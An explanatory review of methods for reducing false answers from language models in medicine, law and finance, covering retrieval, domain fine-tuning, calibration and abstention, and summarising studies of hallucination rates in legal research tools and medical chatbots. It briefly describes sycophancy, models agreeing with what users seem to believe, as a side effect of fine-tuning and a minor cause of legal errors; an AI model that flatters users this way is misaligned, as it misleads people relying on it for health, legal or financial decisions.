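# Technical methods for reducing false medical, legal and financial answers from language models

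## What counts as a false answer, and how is the error rate measured?

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Members of the public ask them about symptoms, contracts and savings, and so do the professionals who advise them. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports that 66% of American physicians use such models. In a survey by the British consumer organisation Which?, 17% of respondents said they rely on AI for financial advice. Many of the answers are good, but some are false. In these fields a false answer can harm someone's health or make them lose their savings or a legal case, so researchers and companies have developed several technical methods for making such answers rarer.

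A language model predicts what comes next in a sequence of words. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* describes two stages in building one. During pre-training, the model learns to make these predictions from a very large body of text that stops at a fixed date, the knowledge cutoff. During fine-tuning, developers adjust the model, typically using human ratings, until it follows instructions and answers helpfully. Neither stage teaches it to look up a verified fact before writing. It produces a plausible continuation, which is often true but reads just as smoothly when it's false. Fine-tuning also has a side effect called sycophancy, a tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to believe.

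*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) explains why models get some kinds of facts wrong more often than others. A model assigns a probability to every statement it could write, so one can use those probabilities to sort statements into valid and invalid. The model's rate of false output is at least about twice its rate of sorting errors, minus correction terms that are small for facts such as birthdays. Birthdays are hard to sort because, unlike spelling, they follow no pattern. In a simplified setting, the share of false answers after pre-training is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text, so if 20% of birthdays appear once, one should expect errors on at least 20% of them. Models rarely get capital cities wrong, because the training text mentions them often. Dosing thresholds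 and statute subsections are presumably more like birthdays than capitals.

Later training removes many of these errors but not all of them, partly because most tests of language models give no credit for "I don't know", so a model scores higher by guessing. False answers are still not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out.

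The main remedies differ in what they change. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) changes the documents the model sees, using a search program to find relevant passages in a collection and supply them with the question. Domain fine-tuning changes the model itself through further training on medical, legal or financial material. Uncertainty measurement addresses the model's estimate of its own reliability. Its goal is calibration, meaning that answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Abstention and referral change the response the person gets. The model may decline to answer, or it may suggest seeing a qualified professional instead of answering, or sometimes in addition.

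How well any of these works depends on what one counts as an error, and researchers and vendors have counted quite different things.

### Kinds of error

The best-known kind of false answer is invention. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) found that a legal research tool from Westlaw had cited a nonexistent paragraph of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, Claude made up an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports an expert audit of answers about European heart-disease guidelines, in which about a tenth of the confirmed errors were fabricated attributions. These were the rarest type of error and, according to the study, the most clinically dangerous.

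The answers in that audit far more often misstated a real guideline. Two thirds of the confirmed errors were in a numeric threshold or in the strength or logic of a recommendation. Legal tools make the same kind of error when they cite a real case for something the court never decided. Westlaw's tool, for example, said a court had recognised players' property rights in the virtual world Second Life, when the court had only described an announcement by the defendant company. A financial equivalent would be an answer that links to a fund's actual prospectus but misstates the fee.

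Information can also be out of date or apply to another place. Which?'s *Can AI really find you the best savings deal?* reports that ChatGPT told a tester that the UK's deposit-protection scheme covers £85,000. The limit had risen to £120,000 several months earlier, on 1 December 2025, and ChatGPT gave the correct figure only after the tester demanded a source. Lexis+ AI applied an abortion-law standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. Medical guidelines are also revised, and the cardiology auditors attributed 37 of the discrepancies they reviewed to mismatched versions.

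A question can also rest on a false premise, which a good answer has to correct. *Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks what to expect after their mother is found to have advanced lymphoma and companions have said that no treatment will follow. The chatbot described palliative care, although advanced lymphoma is treatable and sometimes curable. In September 2025, Which? put 40 questions to six AI tools, according to MoneyWeek's *Can you rely on artificial intelligence for financial advice?* One asked how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance" (an ISA is a British tax-free savings account), and neither ChatGPT nor Copilot pointed out that the allowance is £20,000. Magesh and colleagues included a legal question that asked for a case holding that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise fall on solar panels.

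The word "hallucination" fits harmful omissions least well, because every sentence in the answer may be true. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land but left out that the state's supreme court had struck the law down in the case the tool cited. Which?'s *Can you trust AI?* reported that the tools surprisingly seldom suggested professional advice on legal and financial questions. In medicine, the omission may be a test or a warning.

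Wu and colleagues built their benchmark to measure harmful omissions as well as harmful recommendations. They took 100 cases from real requests that physicians had sent to specialists, listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take across them, and had three board-certified physicians rate each action from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action with a score of 7 or more counts as a harm of omission. Recommending one with a score of 3 or less counts as a harm of commission. Depending on the model, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases carried potential for severe harm, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. An action that the answer implies without stating often counts as missing, which probably inflates the number of omissions. Still, a test that covers only false statements would miss many of the errors that can harm patients.

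### Correct, grounded, or neither

Magesh and colleagues first assess whether an answer is correct, then whether it is grounded, meaning that a valid and applicable source supports its key statements. An answer is ungrounded if it gives no source for those statements, and misgrounded if the source does not support them or does not apply. They illustrate the scheme with the question "Does the Constitution protect a right to same sex marriage?"

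| Answer | Correct? | Grounded? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right | Correct | Grounded | Accurate |
| Yes, with no citation | Correct | Ungrounded | Incomplete |
| "I cannot answer that question" | Refusal | Not applicable | Incomplete |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning | Correct | Misgrounded | Hallucinated |
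| No, there is no such right | Incorrect | Not applicable | Hallucinated |

A hallucination is an answer that states something false or cites a source that does not support what it states. A true answer without a citation is not a hallucination, though the reader has to find the supporting source. Under this scheme, an incomplete answer counts as correct if nothing in it is inaccurate, so omissions need a separate measure.

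The scheme also explains how a vendor can advertise "hallucination-free" citations without the claim being strictly false. LexisNexis promised "linked hallucination-free legal citations", and the links did lead to real documents, which is all the phrase has to mean. Magesh and colleagues observe that, by that standard, a tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* would be free of hallucinations. When they asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it linked to a real case by a different judge. This sort of error is arguably worse than citing a fake case, which a search would expose, because the reader has to open and read the real case to discover that it was misdescribed.

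"Grounded" also has two meanings. Computer scientists often call an answer grounded if it sticks to the documents the model received, regardless of their quality. A summary of an overruled case can be grounded in that sense but misgrounded in the legal sense.

"Hallucination rate" can refer to unrelated quantities. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of medical assistants that keep a memory of the patient, counts refusals as wrong answers and defines the rate as the share of wrong answers that are not refusals. A system that fails on 50 of 100 questions, declining 40 and inventing answers to 10, therefore has a rate of 20%. A system that fails on only five and invents all five answers has a rate of 100%, although it invents half as many. A review of the health-care literature, *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, did not pool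 its sources' results, citing differing definitions of hallucination as one reason.

### Per claim or per answer

Suppose the definition is settled. One still has to choose what to divide by. The claim-level error rate is the share of single statements that are wrong. The answer-level rate is the share of whole answers that contain at least one wrong statement. If each claim has a probability *p* of being wrong, and errors fall independently, an answer with *n* claims contains at least one error with probability

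1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 1% of a model's claims are false and errors are independent, an answer with 20 claims has a 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%, chance of containing at least one false claim. Shortening the answer to five claims lowers that chance to about 5%, even though the error rate per claim is still 1%. Longer answers therefore score worse when errors are counted per answer, but not when they are counted per claim.

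A system with a lower error rate per claim can still give as many faulty answers as another if it makes more claims per answer. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested eight combinations of a search method and a language model, partly on 149 questions about the GDPR, the European data-protection law. GPT-5 with a keyword search wrote 17.9 claims per answer, and 1.5% of its claims were faulty. GPT-4 with a search that matches by meaning wrote 6.9 claims per answer, and 3.0% were faulty. Each combination gave 30 faulty answers, or 20.1%.

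The formula would have predicted about 24% for the GPT-5 system. Part of the gap arises because faulty claims cluster in the same answers. Of GPT-5's 30 faulty answers, 15 contained more than one faulty claim, compared with 3 of GPT-4's 30. In total, GPT-5 made 51 faulty claims and GPT-4 made 33. Which system is better depends on how the answer is used. The claim-level rate is probably more useful to a lawyer who checks every sentence, because it indicates how much of the text they can keep. The answer-level rate should matter more to someone who acts on the answer without checking it.

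Das and colleagues count a claim as faulty if the evidence contradicts it or merely fails to support it, so some of their "hallucinations" would be ungrounded statements under the scheme above. They also give a stricter rate that counts only contradictions, which lowers the share of faulty GDPR answers from one GPT-5 system from 36.2% to 5.3%. The strict figures need some caution because in five of the 16 pairings of system and legal text, the strict answer-level rate is higher than the ordinary one, which could not happen if both counted the same claims against the same evidence.

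### Coverage, points and percentages

A system can also lower its error count by answering fewer questions. The share of questions it answers is called its coverage. Suppose one system answers all 100 questions in a test and gets 10 wrong, while another answers 60, declines 40, and gets 6 wrong. The second system's error rate is lower as a share of all questions (6% instead of 10%), but both systems are wrong on 10% of the questions they answer. Readers therefore need to know the coverage and which denominator the researchers used to interpret an error rate.

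The size of an improvement is similarly ambiguous. A fall in the error rate from 40% to 20% is a drop of 20 percentage points and a relative reduction of one half. A fall from 4% to 2% is also a relative reduction of one half, but a drop of only two points. Press releases tend to report the relative figure, which is the same in both cases, although the first improvement prevents 20 false answers per 100 and the second prevents two.

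### What a fair test needs

A fair test of a method for reducing errors compares the same model with and without the method, using questions like those people ask. Experts in the field grade the answers, and the test reports refusals alongside errors.

A fair test of retrieval uses the same model with and without it, because changing the model can itself greatly change the error rate. Das and colleagues also tested their systems on a national civil code in French. With the keyword search held fixed, replacing the small open model Llama-3.1-8B with GPT-5 cut the answer-level error rate from 45.8% to 8.3%. Someone who compared an old chatbot without retrieval to a new one with it could have credited retrieval with a difference that large.

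A measured error rate depends on how the questions were chosen. For *Cancer-Myth*, Zhu and colleagues generated questions with false premises and kept those that a model had failed to correct. The best of the models they tested, all from 2025 or earlier, fully corrected the false premise in 27% of them. Because the questions were selected for difficulty, that figure does not estimate how often patients in general are misled, and it is now old. The cases that Wu and colleagues used are closer to practice, since they began as requests from working doctors. Few studies observe a system in use. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, a 2026 review by Zhao, Miao and colleagues of 157 health-care studies of retrieval, found that 89% had tested their systems only offline, outside any clinical workflow.

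Human graders are expensive, so researchers often use another language model to check answers. In the cardiology audit, experts reviewed 606 instances that the automatic check had flagged. They confirmed 284 as hallucinations and attributed 235 to checker errors; the rest were mismatched versions or differences between sources. Counting every flag as a hallucination would have more than doubled the confirmed number. An automatic grader can work well if researchers validate it first. The one that Wu and colleagues used agreed with physicians about as closely as physicians agreed with each other.

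Experts also disagree. Magesh and colleagues had a fourth person re-grade a sample of legal answers without seeing the first labels, and the two sets of labels matched 85% of the time, so a gap of a few points between two systems may not mean much. Of the 157 studies Zhao and colleagues reviewed, 94 used human graders, but only 26 of those reported a measure of agreement. Only 41 of the 157 checked whether the retrieved evidence supported the answers, although retrieval is meant to provide that support.

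Kalai and colleagues tried a simple safeguard on four leading models. Each model answered a question twice, checked whether its two answers were consistent, and declined to answer if they were not. All four models gave fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones.

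## Why do legal research tools that retrieve sources still give false answers?

When Magesh and colleagues tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw, in spring 2024, between about a sixth and a third of the answers contained a hallucination. In February of that year, a Thomson Reuters executive had claimed that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". The tools search the companies' collections of statutes and cases and write an answer from the results. Retrieval ought to suit the law well, because publishers have spent decades building and indexing these collections and lawyers expect a citation for every point.

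### From the question to the cited answer

A developer first splits the documents into passages, since a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. For the eight systems in *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) split the GDPR and Luxembourg's civil code into passages of 600 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Neighbouring passages share 120 tokens, so a sentence cut off in one usually appears whole in the other. But because the text is split by length and not by where a rule starts and stops, an exception can end up in a different passage from the rule it limits, and the search may then find only one of them.

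The developer also needs a way to match questions to passages. A keyword search such as BM25 ranks a passage by how many of the question's words it contains, with more weight on rare words. A vector search uses another model to turn every passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the question in the same way and returns the passages with the closest lists. If a tenant asks about getting kicked out, a keyword search may miss a statute on "termination of tenancy". A vector search is more likely to find it, but may return passages that only seem similar.

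On the GDPR questions, the passages from the keyword search supported 82% to 86% of the claims in the reference answers, compared with about 66% for the vector search. Das and colleagues think matching exact words helps when searching legal text. Lexis+ AI's answer about the fictional Judge Luther A. Wilgarten probably went wrong during retrieval. The court order it cited uses the word "judge" nine times and has a plaintiff named William Luther, enough to make it resemble the question.

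A source can also closely resemble the question without giving the rule that applies. Two states can word their rules almost identically but have different law, and an overruled case reads much like a valid one. Follow-up questions make retrieval harder, presumably because they leave out words that the search needs. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reports that in LexRAG, a test using multi-turn legal conversations, the best recall (the share of relevant material found) was only 33%.

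The system then passes the top-ranked passages to the model along with the question. Das and colleagues passed on ten passages, totaling 6,000 tokens, because their most limited model could hold only 8,192 tokens, including the instructions and the answer. If the right passage isn't among the ten, the model has to rely on what it learned in training. Passing on more text can add irrelevant passages that resemble the question, which tend to make answers worse.

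When the model then writes the answer, the retrieved passages make the right words more probable, but the model can still write something they don't support. Magesh and colleagues suggest that when a narrow rule in the passages conflicts with a broad rule that is common in the training data, the model may state the broad one. Court opinions are also easy to misread. An opinion may go through the facts, the losing side's argument and a lower court's ruling before it reaches the holding, the part that decides the legal point, and the model may mistake any of those earlier parts for a statement of the law.

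The model can write citations as it generates an answer, or a separate program can add them afterward by searching for passages that support what the model has already stated.

### The 2024 tests

Magesh and colleagues publicly registered their 202 questions before the study, so they could not pick questions according to how the tools performed. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar-exam practice. Another 70 depended on the jurisdiction or the date, 22 had false premises, and 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion. The researchers tested Lexis+ AI, Ask Practical Law AI and GPT-4 on them between 22 March and 22 April 2024, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research between 23 and 27 May.

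They graded every answer by hand. A fourth person re-graded a sample, and Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.77 out of a possible 1.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19–20% | 62% | about 17% |

GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to the study's chart, which LLRX reproduces. The gap between 43% and 17% is a poor measure of the effect of retrieval, because the researchers' prompt told GPT-4, which had no documents to work from, to cite cases and not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. That probably led it to answer questions it would otherwise have declined. Westlaw's tool appears to run on GPT-4, so 33% against 43% is a closer comparison, although the instructions still differed.

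Ask Practical Law AI has the same hallucination rate as Lexis+ AI but is far less useful. It searches only practice articles by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers, not the underlying cases and statutes, and it gave no complete answer to 62% of the questions. Among complete answers, about 21% of Lexis+ AI's were false, compared with 44% of Westlaw's and a little under half of Ask Practical Law AI's.

Magesh and colleagues made the questions hard on purpose and say their rates don't estimate how often lawyers in general get a false answer. The rates are still far too high to fit the claim of "nearly zero".

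### What went wrong in the answers

The tools list the documents they retrieved, so Magesh and colleagues could compare each list with the answer and infer the likely causes of a hallucination. The table shows the percentage of each tool's hallucinations that each cause contributed to. Some hallucinations had several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
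|---|---|---|---|
| Naive retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Inapplicable authority | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Sycophancy | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Naive retrieval is a failure to find the best sources for the question. When Lexis+ AI was asked to define the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, it relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. Ask Practical Law AI was given a bar-exam question about whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. The issue was negligence, but the tool retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. It apparently didn't identify the issue before searching, as a lawyer would.

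Some answers cite inapplicable authority, meaning a real source that governs something else. When asked about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule, Lexis+ AI cited a case about deadlines in the tax court. The researchers could see which documents a tool had retrieved but not which passages the model received. The passage may have lacked the words that would have revealed the mismatch, or the model may have ignored them.

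Reasoning errors occur when the model has a relevant source and misreads it, as in Westlaw's answer about Second Life. Westlaw also misread *Robers v. United States*, answering that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has got back part of the money. The Supreme Court had held the opposite. According to another answer, the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which no state court can do.

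Sycophancy contributed little to the false answers. When a question contained a false premise, Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's tool and GPT-4 often corrected it, while Ask Practical Law AI mostly declined to answer.

Better search would probably have been the most useful fix for Lexis+ AI. It would have helped Westlaw less, because 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations involved a reasoning error, often after the tool had retrieved relevant documents.

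### Checking the citations

Software can easily catch some citation errors. It can confirm that a case exists by looking it up. Legal publishers' citators, such as Westlaw's KeyCite and Lexis's Shepard's, record how later courts have treated each case, so a tool can also flag one that a court has overruled. Neither check establishes that a case supports the claim it is cited for.

Lexis+ AI's outdated answer on abortion law would have passed both checks. It linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court had overturned, and a positive Shepard's symbol appeared next to it. But *Reynolds* described the older *Casey* standard, which the answer presented as current law. A citator flags the status of the cited case, so the symbol next to *Reynolds* did not show that *Casey* had been overturned.

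Westlaw's checks may even have hidden some errors. Magesh and colleagues repeatedly found rules from overruled cases in its tool's answers, without citations to those cases. They suspect that the system added citations in a second pass and left out any case with a red flag, KeyCite's warning that the case is no longer good law on at least one point. That would remove the citation but leave the bad rule in the answer. Thomson Reuters has published little about the design, so this explanation remains a guess.

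Some lawyers have believed the marketing. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) describes a lawyer who defended their reliance on Lexis+ AI to the court by quoting LexisNexis's "hallucination-free" promise. The lawyer was fined $3,500. LexisNexis later promised fewer hallucinations instead, for instance when it introduced its assistant Protégé in January 2025.

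### Newer tests

More recent tests cover newer models, but none repeats the 2024 study on the same products. For *VLAIR* (2025), the benchmarking company Vals AI collected 200 US legal research questions from law firms. In July 2025, it put them to three legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and to ChatGPT. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing which product had produced them. The legal tools scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%.

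ChatGPT had web search switched on, so the comparison was between retrieval from the open web and retrieval from legal databases. The databases helped with citations, where the legal tools scored 6 points higher on average.

Graders gave each answer from 0 to 3 points for accuracy, and an answer with the right conclusion but minor mistakes or omissions got 2, so a score of 80% does not mean that 80% of the answers were free of errors. LLRX takes the scores to mean that roughly one answer in five contains errors, but the true share could be higher or lower, and that estimate can't be compared with the 17% and 33% from 2024.

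Jurisdiction was still a weak point. Scores were 14 points lower on average on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, though ChatGPT's did not fall. The test also made this easier by giving an instruction with each question, such as "Search California primary law". Even so, the AI products scored only 3% to 80% on a California question about a "sponsor" who sells through an unlicensed broker. Lawyers recognised it as a securities question and scored 100%, while some of the products treated it as a real estate question. Ask Practical Law AI had made a similar mistake when it searched for motions to dismiss.

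Vals AI let vendors withdraw from its benchmark before publication, and at least one participant is a Vals AI customer. The biggest vendors, Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, did not opt in, and vLex withdrew its tool, Vincent AI, before the results came out, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). The report therefore doesn't show whether the products from the 2024 study have improved.

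In their August 2026 study, Das and colleagues tested eight systems, none of them commercial products. Depending on the system, between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one unsupported claim. They ran no model without retrieval, so their results don't show how much retrieval helped, and newer models have since replaced the ones they used (the "GPT-4" in their results is GPT-4o). Each system also searched a single law that was in force, so the study didn't cover overruled cases or conflicts between courts, which caused many of the errors in 2024.

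Das and colleagues' benchmark questions may have been too easy. GPT-4 generated them from the legal texts, and one legal expert checked them. Another expert wrote 142 questions for a second test. On civil-law questions, the error rate of GPT-5 with keyword search rose from 8.3% on the benchmark to 33.8% on the expert's questions. The researchers conclude that their main trends persisted, and the small Llama model did remain weak. But the system with the lowest civil-law error rate on the benchmark had one of the highest on the new questions, so the benchmark is an unreliable basis for choosing between systems.

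False premises in the expert's questions often led to errors. For the GDPR, all six systems in this second test had higher error rates on false-premise questions than on general research questions (30.8% versus 15.6% for GPT-5 with keyword search, for example). For civil law, four of the six did worse on false-premise questions. The original benchmark includes a false-premise question about how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry. The GDPR has no such requirement, but many systems answered as if it did. In the 2024 study, by contrast, accuracy was highest on false-premise questions, perhaps partly because Magesh and colleagues gave credit for a refusal on those questions if it mentioned that the tool had found no relevant sources.

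The companion benchmark paper also explains the odd "strict" rates, which count only contradictions. Das and colleagues compared their automatic checker with an expert's labels. On GDPR claims, only 2.6% of the contradictions the checker reported were real, and it found one of the seven the expert had identified. The strict rates are therefore too unreliable to use. The ordinary rates are also rough, because the same checker failed to recognise about a quarter of the supported GDPR claims as supported.

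In the same paper, the civil-law error rate with keyword search fell from 45.8% to 8.3% when GPT-5 replaced Llama, but the change of model probably accounts for only part of the drop. The retrieved passages supported 65% of the reference claims in the Llama run and 91% in the GPT-5 run, although the search method and documents were supposedly the same. With vector search, the passages supported about 80% of the claims in both runs, and the error rate fell only from 32.1% to 22.0%.

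### What ends up in the lawyer's work

A false answer does less harm if the lawyer catches it. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that measured the finished work instead of the tool's raw output. In the trial, 127 law students did six tasks, such as writing a memo or analysing a complaint. Each student did two tasks without AI, two with Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources, and two with o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model without retrieval (Michigan Law Quadrangle, 2025).

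The trial's March 2025 working paper, quoted in vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025), reports 3 hallucinations in the work done with Vincent AI, 4 in the work done without AI, and 11 in the work done with o1-preview. With roughly 250 assignments in each group, the difference between 3 and 4 is too small to be meaningful. The o1-preview count is more suggestive, but Vincent AI also supplied ready-made prompts and ran on a different model, so retrieval may not explain the whole gap.

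Vincent AI and o1-preview both made the students faster and improved the quality of their work, but few hallucinations do not necessarily mean better legal work. According to LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025), the evidence that either tool improved accuracy was mixed, and o1-preview deepened the analysis more than Vincent AI did.

Checking a tool's output sometimes fails to catch its errors. In the Sixth Circuit case *United States v. Farris* (2026), a court-appointed lawyer was appealing a client's sentence for drug trafficking. A staff member uploaded documents from the lower court to CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI platform, which produced a first draft of the brief. The lawyer worked on the draft for six hours and filed it under the file name "CoCounsel Skill Results", which first made the judges suspicious.

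The brief cited real authorities, but three of its quotations did not appear in them. It also described *United States v. Washington* as reversing a sentencing increase that the court had upheld. The lawyer admitted that the AI had produced the false quotations and that nobody had properly verified the draft. The judges said that citing real cases was no excuse. They removed the lawyer from the case, refused payment for the appeal and referred the matter for possible discipline. The client had to wait while a new lawyer started the briefs again.

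*Farris* shows that a current commercial tool can still attach false statements to real cases, two years after Magesh and colleagues documented the problem. It can't show how often this happens, and drafting a brief is a different task from answering a research question. No independent test of CoCounsel or Protégé appears to have come out in 2026. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes Thomson Reuters' own test, in which experienced attorneys reviewed CoCounsel Legal's performance on 50 complex tasks. Alexander is the company's vice-president for CoCounsel's reliability.

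## How much do retrieval and specialist training help in medicine and finance?

Several medical studies, unlike the main legal tests, compare the same model's answers to the same questions with and without retrieval. Retrieval removes most of the false answers in some studies, but in others it makes little difference or adds a few.

### Where the evidence gets lost

Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, tracked retrieved evidence through every stage of the process. GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B each answered 200 questions twice, once unaided and once with 16 passages from a search of medical articles, guidelines, textbooks and Wikipedia. Half of the questions came from real patients, and half were in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Eighteen medical experts made 80,502 judgements about the 800 answers.

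The search missed most of the evidence needed. For each question, the experts had a list of statements that a good answer must contain, and they counted a passage as relevant if it supported at least one of them, even partly. Only 22% of the passages were relevant, and for 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages were. Together, the passages supported 33% of the essential statements (26% for exam questions and 40% for patients' questions). Exam questions describe a patient at length, so the search can match many details that have little to do with the answer.

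The models then made poor use of what the search had found. The average question had about 3.5 relevant passages. GPT-4o cited 1.8 of them, along with 2.6 irrelevant ones, while Llama cited 1.2 relevant and 1.6 irrelevant passages. More than a third of Llama's references were not among the retrieved passages, and for 77% of those, the researchers could not confirm that the source existed.

With retrieval, the share of GPT-4o's answers that contained at least one false statement rose from 32% to 38%, and Llama's rose from 60.5% to 61.5%. GPT-4o's increase amounts to only 12 answers out of 200, and the experts agreed only moderately about which statements were false. This is therefore weak evidence that retrieval does harm, but better evidence that an ordinary retrieval system may not help.

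Retrieval did help when it found a passage supporting an essential point and the model cited that passage. GPT-4o covered 71.7% of such points, compared with 68.2% without retrieval, and Llama covered 56.9%, compared with 50.5%. But on points that no passage supported, retrieval lowered Llama's coverage from 51.3% to 44.8%. The passages seem to have led the model to leave out points it would otherwise have included.

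Kim and colleagues then tried two changes. They trained a small model on the experts' relevance judgements to filter out irrelevant passages, and they replaced the original search query with the model's first answer. With both changes, Llama's accuracy rose by up to 12 percentage points on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, and by up to 8.2 points on the harder MedXpertQA. GPT-4o gained 3.4 and 6.6 points, respectively. It gained nothing on three other question sets, where it already scored between 86% and 93%.

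These figures overstate what the repairs contributed. Llama scored 52.8% on MedMCQA without retrieval and 64.8% with 32 passages and both repairs. Plain retrieval with 32 passages reached 62.0%, so the repairs account for about 3 points of the 12-point gain. The scores also come from multiple-choice questions, so they don't show whether the repairs made false statements rarer in written answers.

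### Why some tests find large gains

*When Cases Get Rare* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 639 questions about patients whose cases fall outside standard guidelines. GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, though no longer the latest model. It answered 56% of the questions correctly without retrieval and about 82% with retrieved case reports.

This gain is large partly because the model didn't already know the answers to the rare cases. On the MedQA exam questions, GPT-4o scored 92% unaided, which left much less room for improvement, and plain retrieval lowered its score whether it received one passage or 32. The rare-case test also suits retrieval unusually well, because the collection of 53,617 reports includes the report behind each question. A doctor with a new patient can't count on finding a report of the same case, so 26 points is probably close to the most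 that retrieval could add.

Models still made errors when given the right report. For GPT-5.2 and three other leading models, more than 40% of these errors came from doing a different task from the one asked, such as adding further treatments when the question asked only for the single next step. Some of those answers may be medically reasonable even though they don't match the report.

The quality of the document collection also matters. Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, built chatbots that drew on the website of Japan's national cancer information service, on Google results, or on no documents. They asked each chatbot 62 questions in Japanese, half on topics that the cancer service covers. Their broad definition of hallucination includes confident claims that lack medical evidence. The table gives the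 results for GPT-4.

| Documents | Covered topics: answered | Of these, hallucinated | Other topics: answered | Of these, hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer service | 22 of 31 | 0 | 0 of 31 | – |
| Google results | 14 of 31 | 2 | 16 of 31 | 6 |
| None | 31 of 31 | 12 | 31 of 31 | 11 |

On covered topics, the cancer-service chatbot gave 22 answers without a hallucination, compared with 19 from GPT-4 alone, so retrieval did more than suppress bad answers. But the chatbot declined nine questions that the website could have answered. It also declined every question on other topics, where GPT-4 alone gave 20 answers without a hallucination. Whether that is a good trade depends on what patients do after a refusal, since calling a cancer helpline leaves them better off than trying a worse chatbot.

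With Google results, 27% of the answers contained hallucinations, compared with 37% with no documents. When asked which mushroom works best against cancer, the version using Google results named the turkey tail mushroom, as GPT-4 had without documents. A model that relies on its sources will repeat their mistakes. The study is small, and one author classified the answers, consulting a colleague about doubtful ones.

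Retrieval from a good collection helps only if the model can use what it finds. Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, tested five older open models on ten sets of medical questions. Retrieval usually changed the scores by only one or two points, and it often lowered the smaller models' exam results. They scored written answers by overlap with a reference text, which can miss a change in accuracy. A further experiment, which gets closer to the cause, used 100 research questions for which every search method had found enough information to answer. Llama-3.1-70B improved from 41% without documents to 66% with keyword search, while Qwen2.5-72B fell from 38% to 35%. When the researchers mixed in 20 unrelated documents, Llama's score dropped to 26%. Adding that many is a harsh test, although most of the passages in Kim and colleagues' study were irrelevant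 too.

Retrieval looks best when each question has a clear answer in one passage. In *Healthier LLMs*, Feldman, Harris and colleagues (2026) tested models on 7,929 multiple-choice questions that a model had written from passages of British public health guidance. With retrieval from the same guidance, several open models scored about 99%. The best score without retrieval was 92.5%, from the larger GPT-4.5.

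A 99% score on multiple choice does not show how often written answers contain errors. When the models wrote answers to a sample of the questions, an automatic grader rated at most 64% as keeping to the guidance passage. The rest added something, which may be true and may even come from another part of the guidance, since the grader was given only one passage. The grader was also almost useless for detecting factual errors, because its agreement with human reviewers on them was barely better than chance.

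Some systems combine retrieval with other safeguards. *Enhancing Large Language Models for Improved Accuracy and Safety* (2025) describes Med-RISE, which rewrites the question, searches a medical collection and 200 approved websites, summarises the results, and checks the answer's claims before releasing it. Med-RISE lowered hallucination rates by 11.8 to 18 points across four older models, including 12.8 points for GPT-4. Doctors graded the answers, but they also counted illogical steps and departures from the instructions as hallucinations. The study compared the full system with the model alone, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from retrieval.

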